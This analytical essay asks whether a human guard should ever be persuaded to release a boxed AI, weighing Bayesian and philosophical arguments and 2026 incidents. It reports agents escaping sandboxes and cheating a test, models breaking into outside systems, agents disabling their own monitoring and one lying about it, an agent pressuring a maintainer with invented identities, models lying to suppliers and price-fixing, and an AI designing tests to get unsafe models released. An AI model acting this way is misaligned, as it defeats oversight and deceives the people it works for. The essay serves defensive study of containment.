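| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, but rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

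The earlier Grok 4.3 had finished with $35. Most of these models, then, can pursue a simple goal through a simulated year. Nobody told them to lie, but some did. Claude Opus 5.5 once asked its supplier for a discount, didn't get it, and then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices. The competitor matched them. Any human buyer might try the same bluff. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments it had received. But the model that made the most money didn't lie at all, which fits the idea that a patient AI would have little use for frequent lies.

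Real people are harder to manage than simulated suppliers. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop has since improved a great deal. Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could run it much better, though the shop is his own company's project.

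A harder test began on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each to invent and run without human help, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* records 12 sales in total, 11 of them by Claude's businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, but sold nothing.

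The models had only seventy-seven hours to build a business, and the rules forbade them to contact strangers uninvited, so the test measured their ability to win attention more than their patience. It does show that a model can do well for a simulated year and still struggle in its first days with real customers. A boxed AI would have the guard's attention from the start, but she would also be a real person, and the AI would have had no chance to practise on her.

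Long plans also need memory. Vinge's prisoner remembers every year of its captivity, and Grok 4.7 had its notes. A laboratory could erase a boxed AI's memory after each conversation, so that it started the next one without knowing what it had asked for, who had refused, or what it had gained. The guard would still remember its months of good answers, so her trust could grow even though the AI couldn't plan around it. The AI might also leave messages for itself in its work, which it could read if the guard later gave that work back. Erasing its memory would make the AI less useful, because the projects for which a laboratory most wants a very capable AI often take months.

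## Whether a guard should be moved by a good argument

A guard who works with an AI for months will hear many good arguments from it, and one may be for letting it out. Threats and bribes are intellectually easier to deal with, because neither gives her a reason to think release would be safe. An argument might, and it might be right. If she refuses to consider it, she looks unreasonable and could be denying patients a cure. If she does whatever the argument recommends, her decision will depend on how well the AI argues.

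### How little a convincing case proves

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a boxed AI, and release would be safe in 100 of them. A guard who can't tell which kind of AI she has should put the chance that release is safe at 10%. All the AIs argue very well, and 90% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones make a convincing case for release. That makes 90 convincing cases from safe AIs and 720 from unsafe ones. A guard who has heard a convincing case should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to 90/810, or about 11%.

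Now suppose the AIs argue poorly, making a convincing case 50% of the time when release is safe and 5% of the time when it isn't. Guards would hear 50 convincing cases from safe AIs and 45 from unsafe ones, so the estimated chance that release is safe should rise to 53%. A weak persuader's success is much better evidence of safety than a strong one's, because a weak persuader seldom makes a convincing case when release is unsafe.

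| | Very able persuader | Weak persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a convincing case if release is safe | 90% | 50% |
| Makes a convincing case if release is not safe | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that release is safe, after a convincing case | 11% | 53% |
| Chance that release is safe, after a failed attempt | 5% | 6% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same results:

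odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a convincing case if release is safe ÷ chance of one if it isn't).

The odds start at 1 to 9. The able persuader's success multiplies them by only 1.125, and the weak persuader's by 10.

Even a 53% chance that release is safe would be far too low if the AI could be dangerous. If an unsafe release would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, release is worth the risk only when the chance that it is safe exceeds 99%. To raise that chance from 10% to 99%, the guard needs evidence that is 891 times as likely if release is safe as if it is unsafe. A convincing argument could be evidence that strong only if unsafe AIs produced one no more than about once in a thousand attempts.

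She could also go wrong by treating each convincing case as independent evidence. If she does this with ten cases from the able persuader, her estimate rises to 27%. But an AI that can make one convincing case for a false conclusion can probably make ten, so the later ones should barely change her estimate.

These numbers are invented, and a guard who was good at spotting bad arguments could learn more from a convincing one. But listeners in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, so she shouldn't assume she has this skill.

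The blogger Scott Alexander came to a similar conclusion by reading pseudohistory. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes finding Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose cases seemed just as strong but whose theories contradicted one another, so some of them had to be wrong. Now, if somebody brings him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He thinks false arguments in that field convince him as often as true ones, in which case being convinced shouldn't change the odds he gives a theory.

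He doesn't recommend this for everything. He still trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he thinks that only people who never learn this caution can discover that something basic is wrong. A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilization law. According to the student, virtually everyone involved had very convincing arguments. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons. A person can evidently be right to reject a conclusion without having an answer to the argument for it, though Butler may just have been lucky, and plenty of people who reject good arguments turn out to be wrong.

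### When a guard should doubt her own judgement

Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's thinking "higher-order evidence". *Higher Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the examples of learning that one is tired, that one has taken a drug, or that other competent people disagree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the standard example, about a pilot called Aisha. She works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her evidence does support this. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, yet many philosophers think she should become much less confident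 that she has enough.

They say she should set aside the reasoning that is in doubt. Otherwise she could argue that because her calculation is correct, she can't be hypoxic. Many also think her confidence should match how reliable she would expect to be in these circumstances, which is 50%.

A guard who has spent hours with a persuasive AI is in much the same position. She can't find out by rechecking the AI's argument whether it has misled her, because the argument would probably seem sound either way. She has to ask how often people are right when they feel convinced after a conversation like hers, which in the first example was 11% of the time.

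She also cannot rely on a record that she compiled with the same judgement. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out that if Aisha could keep trusting her calculations, she could use them to give herself an excellent record and conclude that altitude never affects her. A guard who marks the AI's arguments as sound whenever they persuade her would end up with an equally worthless record of the AI's honesty.

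Some philosophers reject this whole approach. "Steadfast" philosophers think Aisha should keep believing what her gauges support and dismiss the worry about hypoxia. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, would let her stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports it. They have a point, because Aisha's calculation was right and setting it aside takes her further from the truth. Similarly, a cautious guard will sometimes reject a sound argument for releasing a safe AI. But Aisha would still be irresponsible to set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers, and a guard who has been persuaded by a bad argument feels just as sure as if he had understood a good one.

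Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends refusal on different grounds. He argues that if you know a conclusion is false, you should disregard an argument for it, even if every step seems compelling and you can't find the flaw. For example, you can reject Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible without knowing where they go wrong. This principle would suit a guard who has watched her AI try to break out, but not the guard who sees a 10% chance that release is safe, since she doesn't know that it is unsafe. Fantl also accepts that people who wrongly think they know something will misapply his principle. Higher-order evidence is more useful to the uncertain guard, because she only needs to know that she is easily misled, not whether the AI is safe.

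### When it is better not to listen

A guard may have something to lose by listening, even though she can always ignore what she hears. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that someone who tries to get the best result on average can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before she decides. But the proof assumes she is certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*.

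In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased either way. Without seeing the first toss, she can't expect to gain from any bet. If she sees it land heads, she should think the chance of heads on the second toss is two in three. A small bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, is then worth about 33 cents on average. A large bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, would cost her $2 on average, but she might take it if the first toss made her far too confident. If ε is the chance that she overreacts in this way, then looking at the first toss is worth

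(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

dollars on average. This is negative if ε is more than one in seven. Ann would then do better not to look, even though the toss is real evidence and costs her nothing.

More generally, if she would gain *b* by judging well and lose *L* by misjudging, she should look only if ε, the chance she sees of misjudging, is below *b*/(*b* + *L*). For a guard, the loss might be a catastrophe. If *L* is 999 times *b*, she should decline to hear the case for release whenever she thinks her chance of misjudging it is above one in a thousand. Neth thinks it can be reasonable to avoid a manipulative person even if everything they say is true.

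Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also doubt that it is always wise to gather evidence before acting. They recommend instead that you "make your act depend on the answer to a question". For the guard, that question is whether release is safe. If safe and unsafe AIs argue almost equally well, acting on their arguments makes her decision depend on their skill at arguing instead.

### Deciding in advance

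A guard could decide before any conversation that she will refuse to release the AI, whatever it tells her. This precommitment protects her from arguments she can't judge properly at the time, and it can also protect her from threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and the robber leaves because threats no longer work on him. Likewise, an AI that knows its guard will never release it gains nothing by threatening her or bargaining for its freedom.

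In the example of the 1,000 laboratories, precommitment would keep all 100 safe AIs in their boxes, and the world would lose whatever good they could have done outside. The loss is smaller if somebody can reconsider later using other evidence, because the refusal then only delays release.

Delay might be fatal in an emergency, but most emergencies don't require releasing the AI. If the AI warns that a dam is about to fail, the guard can call the dam's engineers. The hard case is an emergency that only a freed AI could deal with and that leaves no time to check the AI's claim. Such an emergency could happen, but it is also what a dishonest AI would invent.

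Jailers have had to make a similar choice. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Hostages Policy* forbids letting an inmate who holds an employee hostage escape from custody "under any circumstances", but allows exceptions that the Sheriff or Undersheriff personally approves. Officers talking to the inmate can treat the rule as absolute, while someone outside the conversation can still respond to a case nobody foresaw. However, the possibility of an exception gives the inmate a reason to demand to speak to the Sheriff.

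It is less clear that a person can keep such a commitment by willpower alone. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but feared that their song would lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist when he struggled to get free.

Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a resolution as an intention meant to hold firm against desires one expects to have later. Holton thinks people can keep their resolutions, though it usually takes effort. He cites findings that people's blood pressure and pulse rise when they restrain their emotions or control their thoughts. A guard who has resolved not to release the AI might have to make this effort all day.

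A footnote in the same paper raises a worse problem for guards. Holton doesn't think people are weak-willed if they abandon a resolution because they became convinced its premise was false, as long as they aren't rationalizing. So instead of tempting the guard to break her word, the AI can persuade her that the danger she resolved to guard against doesn't exist, and she will feel reasonable rather than weak when she opens the box. To prevent this, she would have to resolve to refuse even if she comes to believe that release is safe.

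That is hard to do sincerely, as Gregory Kavka's "toxin puzzle" illustrates. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, because the money will already be in your account. Most people would gladly drink it for a million dollars, but it is hard to intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that it would be rational to drink the toxin anyway, because you did well to adopt the plan, though others find this absurd.

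Unlike the person with the toxin, the guard will still have a reason to refuse when the time comes, because she predicted that she would probably feel convinced whether or not release was safe.

A guard may also do better not to reconsider her decision at all. According to teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare, it can be rational to stick to a resolution without reconsidering it, even if you would want to change it once you did. But it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that you should change it, and then stick to it anyway. Yudkowsky's rules put guards at risk of this irrationality, because the guards had to keep talking while the AI player pressed them to reconsider. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that a resolve not to reconsider is just as open to temptation as the resolve it protects. If so, a guard should arrange, as Odysseus did, for other people to hold her to her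 decision.

### What she can still learn from the AI

A guard who won't let the AI change her mind about release can still have reason to talk to it. She can let it change her mind about other subjects, such as chemistry, as often as the evidence warrants. She can even discuss the case for release, just as a scholar in Fantl's example can spend a lifetime on Zeno's arguments while remaining completely unwilling to believe that nothing moves.

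But small permissions can add up to a release, so the guard would have to treat any request that widens the AI's access as part of the case for release, however sensible it sounds.

Another objection is that the guard can check many claims without trusting whoever makes them. If the AI gives her two factors of an enormous number, she can multiply them to see whether they are right. Responsible doctors, as Alexander describes them on Slate Star Codex, do something similar. Many of the plausible studies they see are wrong, so they don't trust a finding until repeated studies have confirmed it, and they rely on institutions to sift through the results.

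This is a good objection to ignoring everything the AI offers. The 11% figure describes how far the guard should trust her impression that a case is convincing, and a fact she has checked independently can count for much more. But a selection of true facts can still mislead her. The most important claim is that the AI will behave well once it is free, and she can't check that as she would a multiplication or settle it from the AI's good record in the box.

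### Taking the decision away from the listener

Listening to the AI is so risky because the guard can also open the box. If she couldn't, the loss *L* from misjudging the AI's case would be much smaller, because even if she were completely convinced, the worst she could do would be to write a report in its favor.

American federal prisons use this principle when prisoners take hostages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996) ordinarily leaves the talking to trained negotiators, who carry messages to and from a command centre but have no authority to make decisions. They may not negotiate the captors' release. Captive staff have no authority either, and their colleagues must disregard their orders. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996) explains that the bureau considers captives to be under duress whatever their rank.

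A laboratory could apply the same principle by giving little or no weight to a recommendation to release the AI from anyone who has had long conversations with it, even the director. The comparison isn't exact, because a captive warden who orders his staff to open the gate probably doesn't mean it, whereas a guard whom the AI has persuaded is sincere and may be right. But neither the warden's order nor the guard's recommendation is good evidence that release is wise.

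The arrangement can fail if the guard becomes the AI's advocate. The person who makes the decision may trust her far more than he would trust a machine, and if he studies the AI's argument himself, it could persuade him too. Aisha's situation was easier in this respect because thin air threatened her judgement, and someone on the ground could read the same gauges with a clear head. The argument itself may threaten a guard's judgement, so a colleague who reads it runs the same risk.

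Whoever decides would do better to rely on evidence that the AI didn't choose or write, such as other people's tests of its behaviour or studies of its inner workings. They should still ask how much more likely that evidence would be if the AI were safe than if it were unsafe and knew about the tests.

Separating the roles also does little good if the listener can still grant smaller concessions, as Gene Palmer did at Clinton Correctional.

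## Whether persuasion is the likeliest way out of today's boxes

Rules about who may open a box protect a laboratory only from an AI that needs someone to open it. An AI can get out by persuading a guard, but it can also get through an accidental technical gap, or people can connect it to the outside world because it is more useful that way.

Most of the AI that people use today is already connected to the internet. Companies that sell coding agents give them tools and internet access from the start, so these agents have no gatekeeper to persuade. Braue (2026) in Information Age lists powers that people have given agents, such as changing live software, controlling a user's whole desktop, and changing access permissions. An agent that can change access permissions partly controls its own access.

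Braue also describes an accident at Meta that resembles Vinge's "helpful advice". An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an AI agent answered it without waiting for the employee's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and engineers gained access to a large amount of user and company data that they weren't authorized to see. An employee had weakened the company's security by taking an AI's advice, although the access went to people rather than to the AI, and there is no sign that the agent was aiming for this result.

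### The routes AIs took in 2026

The closest thing yet to a break-out from a real box happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May the company was training research models it didn't plan to release, many of them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. The agents found flaws in a shared service for installing software, then used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In July, agents working on a very hard security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

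The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and no employee had to agree to anything. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and 54 days passed before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate what they were doing. One internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how much it mattered.

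The agents did put pressure on one another. One was planning to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, but reasoned that it shouldn't do real harm and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could be open to manipulation, because they didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. A laboratory that uses one AI to guard another should probably worry that the guard could be persuaded too.

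*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no human took part in the conversation, so the models had nobody to persuade. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

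In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite good evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested a new automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. This monitor would have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, would have caught the incident. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 was rationalizing rather than trying to fool a monitor.

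Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the conversation that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The experiment was on AIs, so it is weak evidence about people, but it fits the idea that someone who hasn't followed the whole conversation can judge it better.

OpenAI's cases from October 2026 are not clearly examples of either persuasion or a technical gap. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent moving a program removed its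 monitoring so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitoring.

Whoever wrote those instructions didn't know they were acting as a gatekeeper. The agents found permission in instructions about something else, so they didn't argue for it. The false denial is closer to ordinary persuasion, but it came afterwards, when a truthful answer might have led the user to put the monitor back. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

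### Has an AI talked anyone into it?

People approve agents' requests for access all the time, but as of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case in which an AI persuaded someone to give it wider access when they had meant to refuse.

In the nearest case, from AISI's testing, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to the institute's description, quoted in CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but a human maintainer spotted the problem and refused. SAN's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’* reports that another agent sent deceptive emails aimed at particular people, but these attempts also failed.

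The agent in this case wasn't in a box. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet. A boxed AI also couldn't present its guard with invented colleagues if it had only one channel and the guard knew who was using it. But when the agent needed a person's approval to reach its goal, it tried to influence that person.

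| Incident | How the AI got its access | Whether it tried to persuade a person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents, May to July | Flaws in shared software | No |
| Claude in four security exercises | A mistake in the set-up | No, since no person was in the conversation |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's testing | The testers gave it internet access | Yes, and the maintainer refused |
| OpenAI's coding agents, October | They already had it, and read instructions as permission to weaken monitoring | Not beforehand, though one lied afterwards |

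The pattern is similar in a larger collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against what their users wanted. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. METR's summary doesn't mention any agent persuading someone to give it more access.

METR's criteria would tend to exclude such a case, however, because they require an agent to have acted clearly against its user's intention. If the agent had talked the user into agreeing, the user would by then have intended the action. In its search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This is a good way to find a model that got onto the internet, but it would tend to miss one that convinced an engineer to connect it the following week.

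Successful persuasion would also look like an ordinary decision by the staff. Failures should be easier to see, because someone who refuses a request for release has good reason to mention it, as happened with the maintainer's refusal. If models often made such requests, some of the refusals would probably have become public. The lack of cases is therefore fair evidence that models rarely campaign openly for release, but much weaker evidence that such campaigns would fail.

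### Models that stay inside the company

The closest thing to a boxed AI today is a model that a company keeps for its own use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

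This is a very loose box. It keeps customers away from the model, but employees can talk to it and give it work, which may include the company's own code. The agents that turned off OpenAI's monitoring were doing internal coding jobs. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was also internal, and OpenAI had never planned to release it.

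An internal model also has many potential gatekeepers. Anyone who can give it a password or run its code can grant a small release, though only executives can decide to sell it to the public, which is the large one. One researcher expects that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Staff who use that reasoning to decide how far to trust a model would then be relying on the model's own account of itself.

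### Gatekeepers who want to say yes

Executives at an AI company gain a product to sell by opening the box, while the guard in Yudkowsky's game gains nothing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's "breakneck" pace in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models while preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

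In this case, OpenAI's executives decided not to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

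Other decisions also slowed OpenAI's work or used more of its computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that the company paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down." According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new safety controls add about 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses in development. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

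Affection and convenience didn't prevent the shutdown either. In another post, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" and was encouraged that the company had taken down "a well loved system" for more testing, even though this slowed its own work. Staff at an AI company can evidently like a model, depend on it, and still switch it off. Blake Lemoine and the campaign for GPT-4o make attachment to an AI look harder to resist than it was here.

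So companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But these refusals followed months of embarrassing incidents, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further cases as critical and neither found nor disclosed them until months after they happened. A refusal also covers only one model, and by the end of November people outside OpenAI were using that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra may be much safer, or OpenAI may have found it harder to refuse a second time, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

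The AI did not need to argue for its own release in any of these decisions. Customers want the product, investors want the revenue, and competitors are about to launch their own. An AI that wanted to be released could rely mostly on these pressures.

### How much of the risk is persuasion

Judging by the record of 2026, persuasion looks like a side issue. Most systems are already connected to the internet, and the isolated ones got out through gaps in software or in how a test was set up. A laboratory with limited money would do better to fix its sandboxes than to train its guards to resist persuasion. Even a persuasive AI would have little reason to spend months befriending a guard if it could get onto the internet within hours, and asking for access might put people on alert.

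Laboratories are now fixing the technical gaps, which weakens this view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance each month of getting out through a technical gap and a 1% chance of talking its way out, for a total of about 11%. The laboratory then improves its security until the monthly chance of a technical escape is also 1%.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
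|---|---|---|
| Chance per month of a technical escape | 10% | 1% |
| Chance per month of persuading someone | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of getting out within a year, by either route | 75% | 22% |
| Chance of getting out by persuasion within the year | 7% | 11% |
| Persuasion's share of all escapes | 9% | 50% |

The improvement is clearly worth making, since it cuts the total risk by more than two thirds. But the chance that the AI talks its way out rises from 7% to 11%, even though the AI is no more persuasive than before, because an AI that would have escaped through the gap now stays in the box and keeps talking to people. If the AI also tries harder to persuade people once the technical routes close, as the agent did with the maintainer, the figure would be higher than 11%.

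Better safeguards can also create new opportunities for persuasion. OpenAI built a monitor for a long-running model that watches for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. When the monitor detects one, it can pause the work and alert the user. The user then has to decide whether the model may continue, and he probably wants the job finished. Because the model needs his approval to go on, it could try to persuade him that the step was necessary.

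The same could happen with decisions about whether to release a model. Linch thinks persuasion is among the most important things to watch for, and that many people in AI safety treat it as just one of many. One method Linch has in mind requires no false statements, because the persuader only chooses which real experiments to run. Companies already use AI to help check AI, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million transcripts, so a model could one day influence how people test it or its successors.

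Suppose executives think a new model has a 20% chance of being safe, and will release it if a test raises that chance to at least 50%. Out of 1,000 such models, a perfect test would pass only the 200 safe ones. But an AI that wants as many releases as possible could design a test that passes all 200 safe models and 200 of the 800 unsafe ones. A pass would then mean a 50% chance of safety, so the executives would release all 400. The AI wouldn't have to lie, and the executives could know the test's error rate and reason correctly from it.

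If π is the chance of safety before the test and τ is the higher chance that the executives demand, the largest share of models that any such test can get released is

π / τ.

If 20% of models are safe (π) and the executives require 50% confidence that a model is safe before releasing it (τ), the AI can get at most 40% of models released. If they require 99%, it can get at most 20.2% released, or about 202 models in 1,000, of which two are unsafe. Under such a strict standard, the AI gains almost nothing by choosing tests cleverly, provided the executives keep to the standard when a competitor is about to launch. If they lower it from 99% to 50%, the AI can get 200 unsafe models released instead of two.
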